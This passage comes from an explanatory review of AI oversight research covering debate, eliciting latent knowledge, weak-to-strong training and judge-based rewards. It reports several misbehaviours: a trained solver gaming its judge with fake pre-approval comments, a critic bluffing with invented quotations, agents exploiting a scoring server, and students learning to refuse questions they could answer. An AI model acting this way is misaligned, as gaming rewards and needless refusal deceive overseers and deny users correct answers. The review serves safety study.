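To see whether judges did their own checking, the researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in 91–100% of debates. The GPT-OSS judge did so in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 61–67% of consultancies but only 25–53% of debates. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise what the two sides had said. On code, the researchers read only about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and true answer.

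It is less clear whether the successful judges relied on their own checks. Their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, as it would have if they had copied the critic's verdict. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", although the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. But the problems the critic got wrong were probably also harder, which would lower the judge's recall even if it had checked everything itself.

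Copying the critic worked here because the critic was more accurate than the judge and had no incentive to mislead, since it was free to agree or disagree and had not been trained to win. Copying would be dangerous if the critic were rewarded for persuading judges to reject correct answers.

The two conditions are also hard to separate from each other and from general ability, because both failed in the same two pairings, which used the weaker models. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The judge and critic always came from the same developer, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another developer would not have.

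Rebuttals did not help in these tests. In the successful pairings, a full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, so a developer who wants a verdict on one answer can skip the later rounds. On code, adding a second consultant did not bring consultancy up to the level of debate, which suggests that the benefit came from having a critic rather than from using more computation.

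Judges will face larger knowledge gaps if strong models keep improving faster than their overseers. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate and the party game Mafia, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given Elo gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger. If the judge stays the same, a critic that improves along with the proposer can at best slow this decline.

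### Subjects the judge knew little about

The patient who is told to take methotrexate daily may already have a wrong belief about how people take such drugs, which is a different problem from missing a passage of a story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) comes closest to her situation. Carro and colleagues chose 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). They divided each topic into 10 subtopics and wrote one true and one false statement about each subtopic.

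One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the participants began with the right general belief and half with a wrong one. Each chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of at most 100 words each and no documents to quote, so the judge had only their word for any factual claim.

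Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A third group read a debate on one subtopic and answered a question about another from the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This increase was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the debate had changed their general belief.

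The study's 507 human decisions are spread over five conditions. The percentages for the main debate condition match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. With a sample this small, the final accuracy could plausibly be from about 47% to 67%, so it may be no better than a coin toss. The debate group also began 10 points behind the consultancy group, probably by chance, which left it more room to improve. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

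Another problem is that the experiment used only 10 topics. About nine people in the main condition judged each one, and people reading about the same topic are likely to make the same mistakes. Much of the gain could come from two or three topics on which the true side happened to have unusually good arguments. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that debate can move people's mistaken beliefs toward the truth, but the size of the effect on other subjects is unknown.

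*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on a much more familiar subject, COVID-19. People judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. Here too, each participant judged several claims, so there were far fewer people than sessions.

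Carro and colleagues also used AI judges, with mixed results. The table shows the accuracy of judges who had no instructions about what to believe, before and after they read the debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
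| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct few mistakes and risked changing many correct answers. Gemma, an open model with 4 billion parameters, picked the true statement 72% of the time without debate but did no better than chance after reading both sides. Good arguments for opposite conclusions can evidently lead a weak judge away from answers it would otherwise get right. Developers using a small judge should first check its accuracy without debate.

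The researchers then instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. When the assigned belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps defending an assigned belief may only be following instructions, whereas a person who is mistaken about a drug wants to be corrected.

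### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote among several judges to correct for individual mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' data, votes by groups of people were more accurate than single judges. The accuracy of group votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Single verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when the judge was at least 85% confident, which was true of about a quarter of the verdicts.

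Discussing the debate didn't improve people's accuracy further, which was 63.0% after they read it and 62.2% after they discussed it. Using a larger panel of three or seven AI judges didn't improve accuracy either. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had been assigned the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

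Panels of different models did better. Discussion among seven judges from several model families raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is to be expected, since copies of one model mostly share the same knowledge gaps.

### Training models to debate

The original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, but none of these experiments did so. An early attempt at this training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate afterward, while training consultants to be convincing produced no such gain. But the debaters had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so the experiment didn't show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers.

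*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) tests debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model's verdicts serve as the rewards. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In the ordinary version, the model (Alice) wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who saw the solution, wrote a short critique, and received the remaining share as his reward. Bob's role is to make Alice's reward more accurate, so the developers keep only Alice's first answer after training.

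Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to write comments that imitated the judge and implied the solution had already passed. About 90% of her solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, these comments were absent late in training, and the judge could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer.

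Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge. The difference at the peak is small, and the analysis somewhat overstates its certainty by counting several attempts at the same question as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training in time.

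In early runs without a word limit, Bob, the critic, won on almost every question by writing at length, which the judge mistook for substance. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevent Bob from fully explaining a subtle error. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training but rarely did later, since his reward came only from Alice's losses. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues for a client whether or not they are guilty, and they accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve.

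That arrangement depends on a judge who can detect the lies. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob bluffed by inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique made up for much of this, bringing accuracy with the weakened judge close to what the normal judge supported without her reply. Rebuttals are more useful when the critic is lying, which may be why they didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where the critics weren't trying to win.

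The invented quotations were an avoidable failure, since the question and Alice's solution were available to check. Software that highlighted only genuine quotations, as Michael and colleagues' did, would have exposed them with very little effort.

Another of the team's experiments points to a harder problem. A model can find the right answer and still have trouble convincing the judge. The team froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions well when his reward depended on classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

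*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent project that also had trouble with the critic. The project trained Qwen3-30B on easier maths problems with a weaker judge. The model's solutions improved, but the judge's verdicts got worse because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In one version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when no reply was possible. The DeepMind team thinks the problems were too easy for the model, which could solve most of them before training.

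### Which gap debate has bridged

The evidence that debate helps is strongest for judges who lack a document that the debaters have. Debate works there because the debaters can show the judge passages known to be genuine, and each has a reason to show what the other leaves out. Debate also helps judges who have all the information but struggle to find the mistake, provided they can follow an objection and the critic is better than they are at finding errors. In the second case, the successes were on code, puzzles and some maths, where one concrete counterexample can settle the question.

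Debate is much less certain to help a judge who lacks facts about the world and can't look them up. The main evidence comes from 92 people reading about 10 topics, and the final score might be due to chance. Results for AI judges range from a modest gain to a collapse. In Carro and colleagues' study, one debater always defended the truth, which wouldn't happen if the debaters were two copies of a model that shared a false belief.

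For the methotrexate patient, this suggests that whether the second model can show her the package leaflet matters more than how well it argues. If it can, her problem resembles a QuALITY question, which debate handles well, but if it can't, she has to decide which of two confident answers to believe. An experiment could measure the difference by running the same debates on unfamiliar facts with and without verified quotations. If most of the benefit disappeared without the quotations, improving the judge's access to sources would take fewer resources than adding debaters.

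## Drawing out what the strong model already knows

The package leaflet helps the methotrexate patient because she can trust the people who wrote it. Many hard questions have no such trusted source, and the strong model may be the only place to get the fact. The judge then doesn't need to know the fact if somebody can get the model to state it reliably. Getting the model to do so is called elicitation, and it includes drawing out knowledge that the model wouldn't state by default.

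The simplest way to find out what the strong model knows is to ask it, but the reply is only the model's claim, and training may have shaped it to please the judge. Researchers have therefore tried training the strong model on a weaker judge's labels, searching for mutually consistent answers, and reading answers from the model's internal computations. None of these methods can recover a fact that the strong model never stored.

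### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's locks and other machinery. It uses a predictor, a model that predicts what a camera in the room will show next, given the camera's current view and a possible series of actions. The system considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

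People can judge the video but often can't follow the actions. A plan that stops a thief and a plan that lets the thief swap the diamond for a fake both produce a video of a diamond on a pedestal. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the swap would happen, a simple fact that the judge doesn't know.

Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. The researchers hope the reporter will then answer truthfully about plans too clever for people to follow.

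Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator uses the predictor's calculations to work out what happened to the diamond and reports that. A human simulator instead reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
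|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and the two reporters agree on both, so training on those labels does not favour the direct translator. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if people get 10 of 1,000 labels wrong, a perfect human simulator repeats the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

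The same thing could happen with drugs. Suppose a judge knows the dosing of common medicines but assumes that all arthritis tablets are taken daily. A model that gives the true dosing interval and a model that gives the interval the judge expects will earn the same rewards for every drug whose dosing the judge knows. But methotrexate is taken weekly for arthritis, so the judge will reward the model that says it is taken daily.

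Christiano and colleagues then look for better labels. A trusted person could operate the building, try to fool the other people watching, and afterwards label what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows.

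AI assistants could teach people that physics, perhaps through debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work as intended, and conclude that the predictor could still know more than its judges. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's parameters during training. For some kinds of knowledge, this may take much less computation than discovering the same thing in a form people can understand.

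Another approach is to change what training rewards. The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could earn this reward by making its answers partly random.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. They say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they don't claim it would usually be the human simulator. Experiments can give some idea of which one it finds in current models.

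### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In 2023 a team at OpenAI used small language models as stand-ins for human judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did the following for each task:

- They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
- They trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
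- They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model can do on the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

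A student can beat the teacher whose labels it learns from because a large pretrained model can already tell many things apart, such as true statements from false ones, and the labels mostly indicate which distinction the teacher intends. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the intended distinction is the easiest thing to learn from the labels. But if the teacher labels every drug taken weekly as daily, the student can easily learn that mistake too. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

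The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This last task is the closest to a judge's real work, because developers use such predictions as rewards.

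Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term made results slightly worse when teacher and student were close in size. Training a chain of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but not with predicting preferences.

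The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between them was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, a student that simply imitates its teacher should end with a PGR of zero.

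They also list reasons why supervising a future model could be harder than their experiment suggests. Such a model will have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate a human judge more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small language model, which would make the human simulator more likely. Their models were also trained on a lot of text written by people who could do these tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text.

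Later results have been mixed. Of the modifications tested in EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained image classifiers on a weaker teacher's labels, using images that differed from those the teacher had learned on. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its teacher. A human judge would face a similar mismatch when using experience with familiar cases to label unfamiliar ones.

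The highest performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They had a model with 0.5 billion parameters teach one with 4 billion to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

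But unlike a real overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. They sometimes exploited the setup, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best, or by noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem is often right. Their best method also worked on maths and coding problems, while another worked only on maths. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely.

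### Looking for answers that fit together

A judge's labels do harm when they are wrong, so some researchers leave them out and rely instead on the fact that true answers must be consistent with each other.

Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong study, and other colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022. It uses a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model calculates internally as it reads) and gives a probability. Take the question "Do people take methotrexate once a week?" The researchers run the model on it twice, once with "yes" added at the end and once with "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small on average over many questions:

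(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second is small when the probe gives at least one of them a probability near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 for both scores 0.25. The formula doesn't use the right answer to any question. But it treats true and false alike, so after the probe has divided the answers into two groups, somebody still has to say which group is true.

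Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the drug's name begins with M, and do the opposite for all other drugs. It would get the best possible score, zero, on every question while containing no information about dosing. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's consistency requirement in this way. In its experiments, methods like CCS seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was not always what the model knew.

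Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) applies the idea to whole sets of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For a set *D* of claims *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the score is

*U*(*D*) = α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − *I*(*D*)

*P* is the probability the model gives a label after seeing the others, *I*(*D*) is the number of contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between the two. If the model can predict each of 100 labels with 90% confidence from the other 99, the sum is about −11. At 60% confidence, it is about −51, so the first set scores higher. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions keeps the search from doing this, because "daily" and "weekly" can't both be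 right.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts by labeling about eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

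Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on ICM's labels. These models did as well as models trained on the correct labels at checking school maths solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For judging which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels worked better than crowd workers' labels. The researchers thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments with the correct labels deleted from the data file, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

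One test of ICM resembles the judge's problem more closely. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which was the man's. Five people got about 60% right. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the people's labels did much worse, so here the less informed judges' labels held the model back.

They also trained a reward model for Claude Sonnet 4 on ICM's labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code.

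ICM can't draw out what the model has no way to know. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. For the same reason, it presumably couldn't recover a hospital's own prescribing rules or a company's policy on which requests to refuse.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways of finding answers that are jointly likely under a pretrained model. Its main theorem is that this works when the model's prior closely approximates the process that produces the true answers. If most of the training data about a drug repeats the same mistake, the mistaken answers may have the highest joint probability.

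### Where consistency picks the wrong thing

The benchmarks that ICM does well on may be unusually easy for it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, bootstrapped few-shot prompting and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, using data with problems that real judging tasks are likely to have. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, has the model label examples, shows it those labels, and has it label the examples again.

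One problem is that the methods may pick up a feature that stands out more than truth. Adding features unrelated to correctness to maths solutions, such as sycophantic wording or a change of tense, made the methods perform worse, and the most prominent features worsened them most. Most methods also sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, although the prompt was clearly about truth.

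Another problem is that the errors a judge most needs to catch are often rare. The experiments used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. The methods that don't use labels did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, and often did worse when 1% or none were.

The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be unsure about the opinions. Many methods were at least as confident about them as about the maths, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. This shows how a method that relies on consistency can settle on a popular view instead of a fact.

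Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining several probes and training a probe on both consistency and correct labels for an easy task. Each helped in some cases, but no method was reliable on all three problems. They didn't test weak-to-strong training, and they acknowledge that some of their mixtures were artificial.

ICM's success on TruthfulQA is some evidence against the worry about popular errors, because the set was designed so that its wrong answers are popular. Llama 3 had evidently learned that people often get these questions wrong. But TruthfulQA had been public for years before Llama 3, so the answers may have been in its training data. The set also covers misconceptions that somebody has already identified. If nobody has noticed an error, the training text contains no correction for a model to learn from.

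### Reading the model's activations

When researchers can label some examples, they can train a probe on those labels instead of relying on consistency. They hope the probe finds a pattern that tracks the truth even when the model's output is false.

Testing this requires a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) trained models to make mistakes only in some contexts. Simple probes could usually recover the right answer even when the models gave the wrong one. This is the best direct evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. However, these models were deliberately trained to give wrong answers. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might store the truth in a form that is harder to recover.

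A probe trained on a less informed judge's labels could learn to detect what the judge would believe instead of what is true, and such a probe would fit those labels at least as well. Access to the activations therefore doesn't remove the difficulty with the diamond. It helps most when people can get correct labels for cases where the model's output is wrong, as they could with the quirky models.

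### What a judge's verdicts teach

In all of this work, the student learns from labels or from its own consistency. Developers more often use a judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what the judge's knowledge contributes in that setting, using 814 training runs with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

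The models learned to answer short factual questions from memory or to say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering paid off only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others. The graders were:

- an answer key;
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model;
- five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which judged without seeing the correct answer;
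- one of those models with the correct answer in front of it;
- the student's own most common answer before training.

At their normal setting, the small judges accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and the students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore required a judge to assign a higher probability of correctness before accepting an answer. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers.

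A grader's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. With the graders that knew the correct answers, training turned 1.5 to 2 answers in 100 from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Some of these changes also occurred when the grader was the student's own vote. Allowing for that, the grader's knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. That knowledge also didn't make the students better at choosing when to answer. An untrained student that answered each question 32 times and declined the questions on which its answers disagreed most chose about as well as the trained students.

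Yue and Vance's explanation is that rewards only strengthen some of the answers a student already produces, and the student cannot consult a grader on new questions. A grader's verdicts can draw out or suppress what the student knows, but they are a very inefficient way to add new knowledge.

The judges' doubts about whole categories of questions did carry over to Llama. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but at the strictest setting the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

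The table shows some results for Llama trained on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people and places. The score is the average reward on new questions, recalculated with the true answers and multiplied by 100, so declining every question would score 50.

| Grader | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
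| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Student's own vote | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen judge, normal setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

To test whether the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those 12. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. With a list as lenient as the answer key, refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

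The judge knew these capitals. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right, but the strict setting required more than 98%, so being slightly less sure about one category was enough to cause rejections. The student then went further, refusing most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. Adding judges didn't help, because they were less sure about the same category. A majority vote of five, set to be equally strict, removed 85% of the category for one student and 95% for the other.

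A developer could easily miss the damage, because neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate would show that students had stopped answering a category of questions. Students trained by the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, about as many as the 26.6 refused by students whose correct answers had been rejected at random. Yue and Vance recommend checking before training which kinds of confident answers a judge rejects, and counting refusals by category afterwards.

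### The student's own vote

Yue and Vance trained students on their own majority vote, which requires neither labels nor a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer; otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of model and question set, students trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, a difference well within the noise. Students trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2 points higher than those trained with the vote, so a grader that knows more still helped.

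The vote works only if agreement is a good sign of truth. For most combinations of student and question set, an answer was right half the time once 8 to 23 of the student's 32 samples agreed on it. For Qwen on one set of trivia questions, it took 29. The vote then rewarded many confident mistakes, and the student scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right number takes a sample of correct answers.

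Common misconceptions cause the same failure and are harder to catch. A model that had learned the wrong dosing interval for methotrexate might give it in all 32 samples, and no threshold would help.

On one question set, the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because they didn't match its wording. Llama learned to decline 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up declining all of them. This makes the vote's tie with the answer key a little less impressive, since the key was a weak baseline on those questions.

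These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters giving answers of a few words. Yue and Vance repeated the main measurements only on smaller models, and a training penalty kept the students close to their original behaviour. They haven't shown that blind spots spread the same way in long answers, or in the frontier models that most need overseeing. A test on a different kind of task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections didn't cluster in categories.

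### Knowledge that stays hidden

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the student trained by the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about. It had kept the knowledge but learned not to use it. For a judge, this is the reverse of a popular error, because the model appears to lack the knowledge when asked in the ordinary way. Someone would have to suspect that the answer was there before trying to elicit it.

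Blocking a phrase works because the model wasn't trying to hide anything. A model that deliberately concealed what it knew could name the wrong capital instead. Canavan and colleagues note that their tests don't cover models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

They also point out that elicitation can fail without anyone noticing, because it is most useful where nobody has the right answers. Good results on school maths give little assurance about a task with different problems, just as a reporter that does well on clumsy thieves may still fail on clever ones.

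If finding the truth takes a lot of work but is possible, people can check a random sample of the hard cases. A method that is wrong about 10% of them would get through 30 such checks without an error only about 4% of the time. A pharmacist could do this for drug doses in an afternoon. But a random sample may miss errors that are concentrated in a small category. The 12 known former-state capitals made up 1.6% of the training questions, and a random sample of 30 questions would include at least one from a category that size only 38% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 186 checks. Sampling also doesn't help with the diamond if the thief's fake passes every test that people know how to do.
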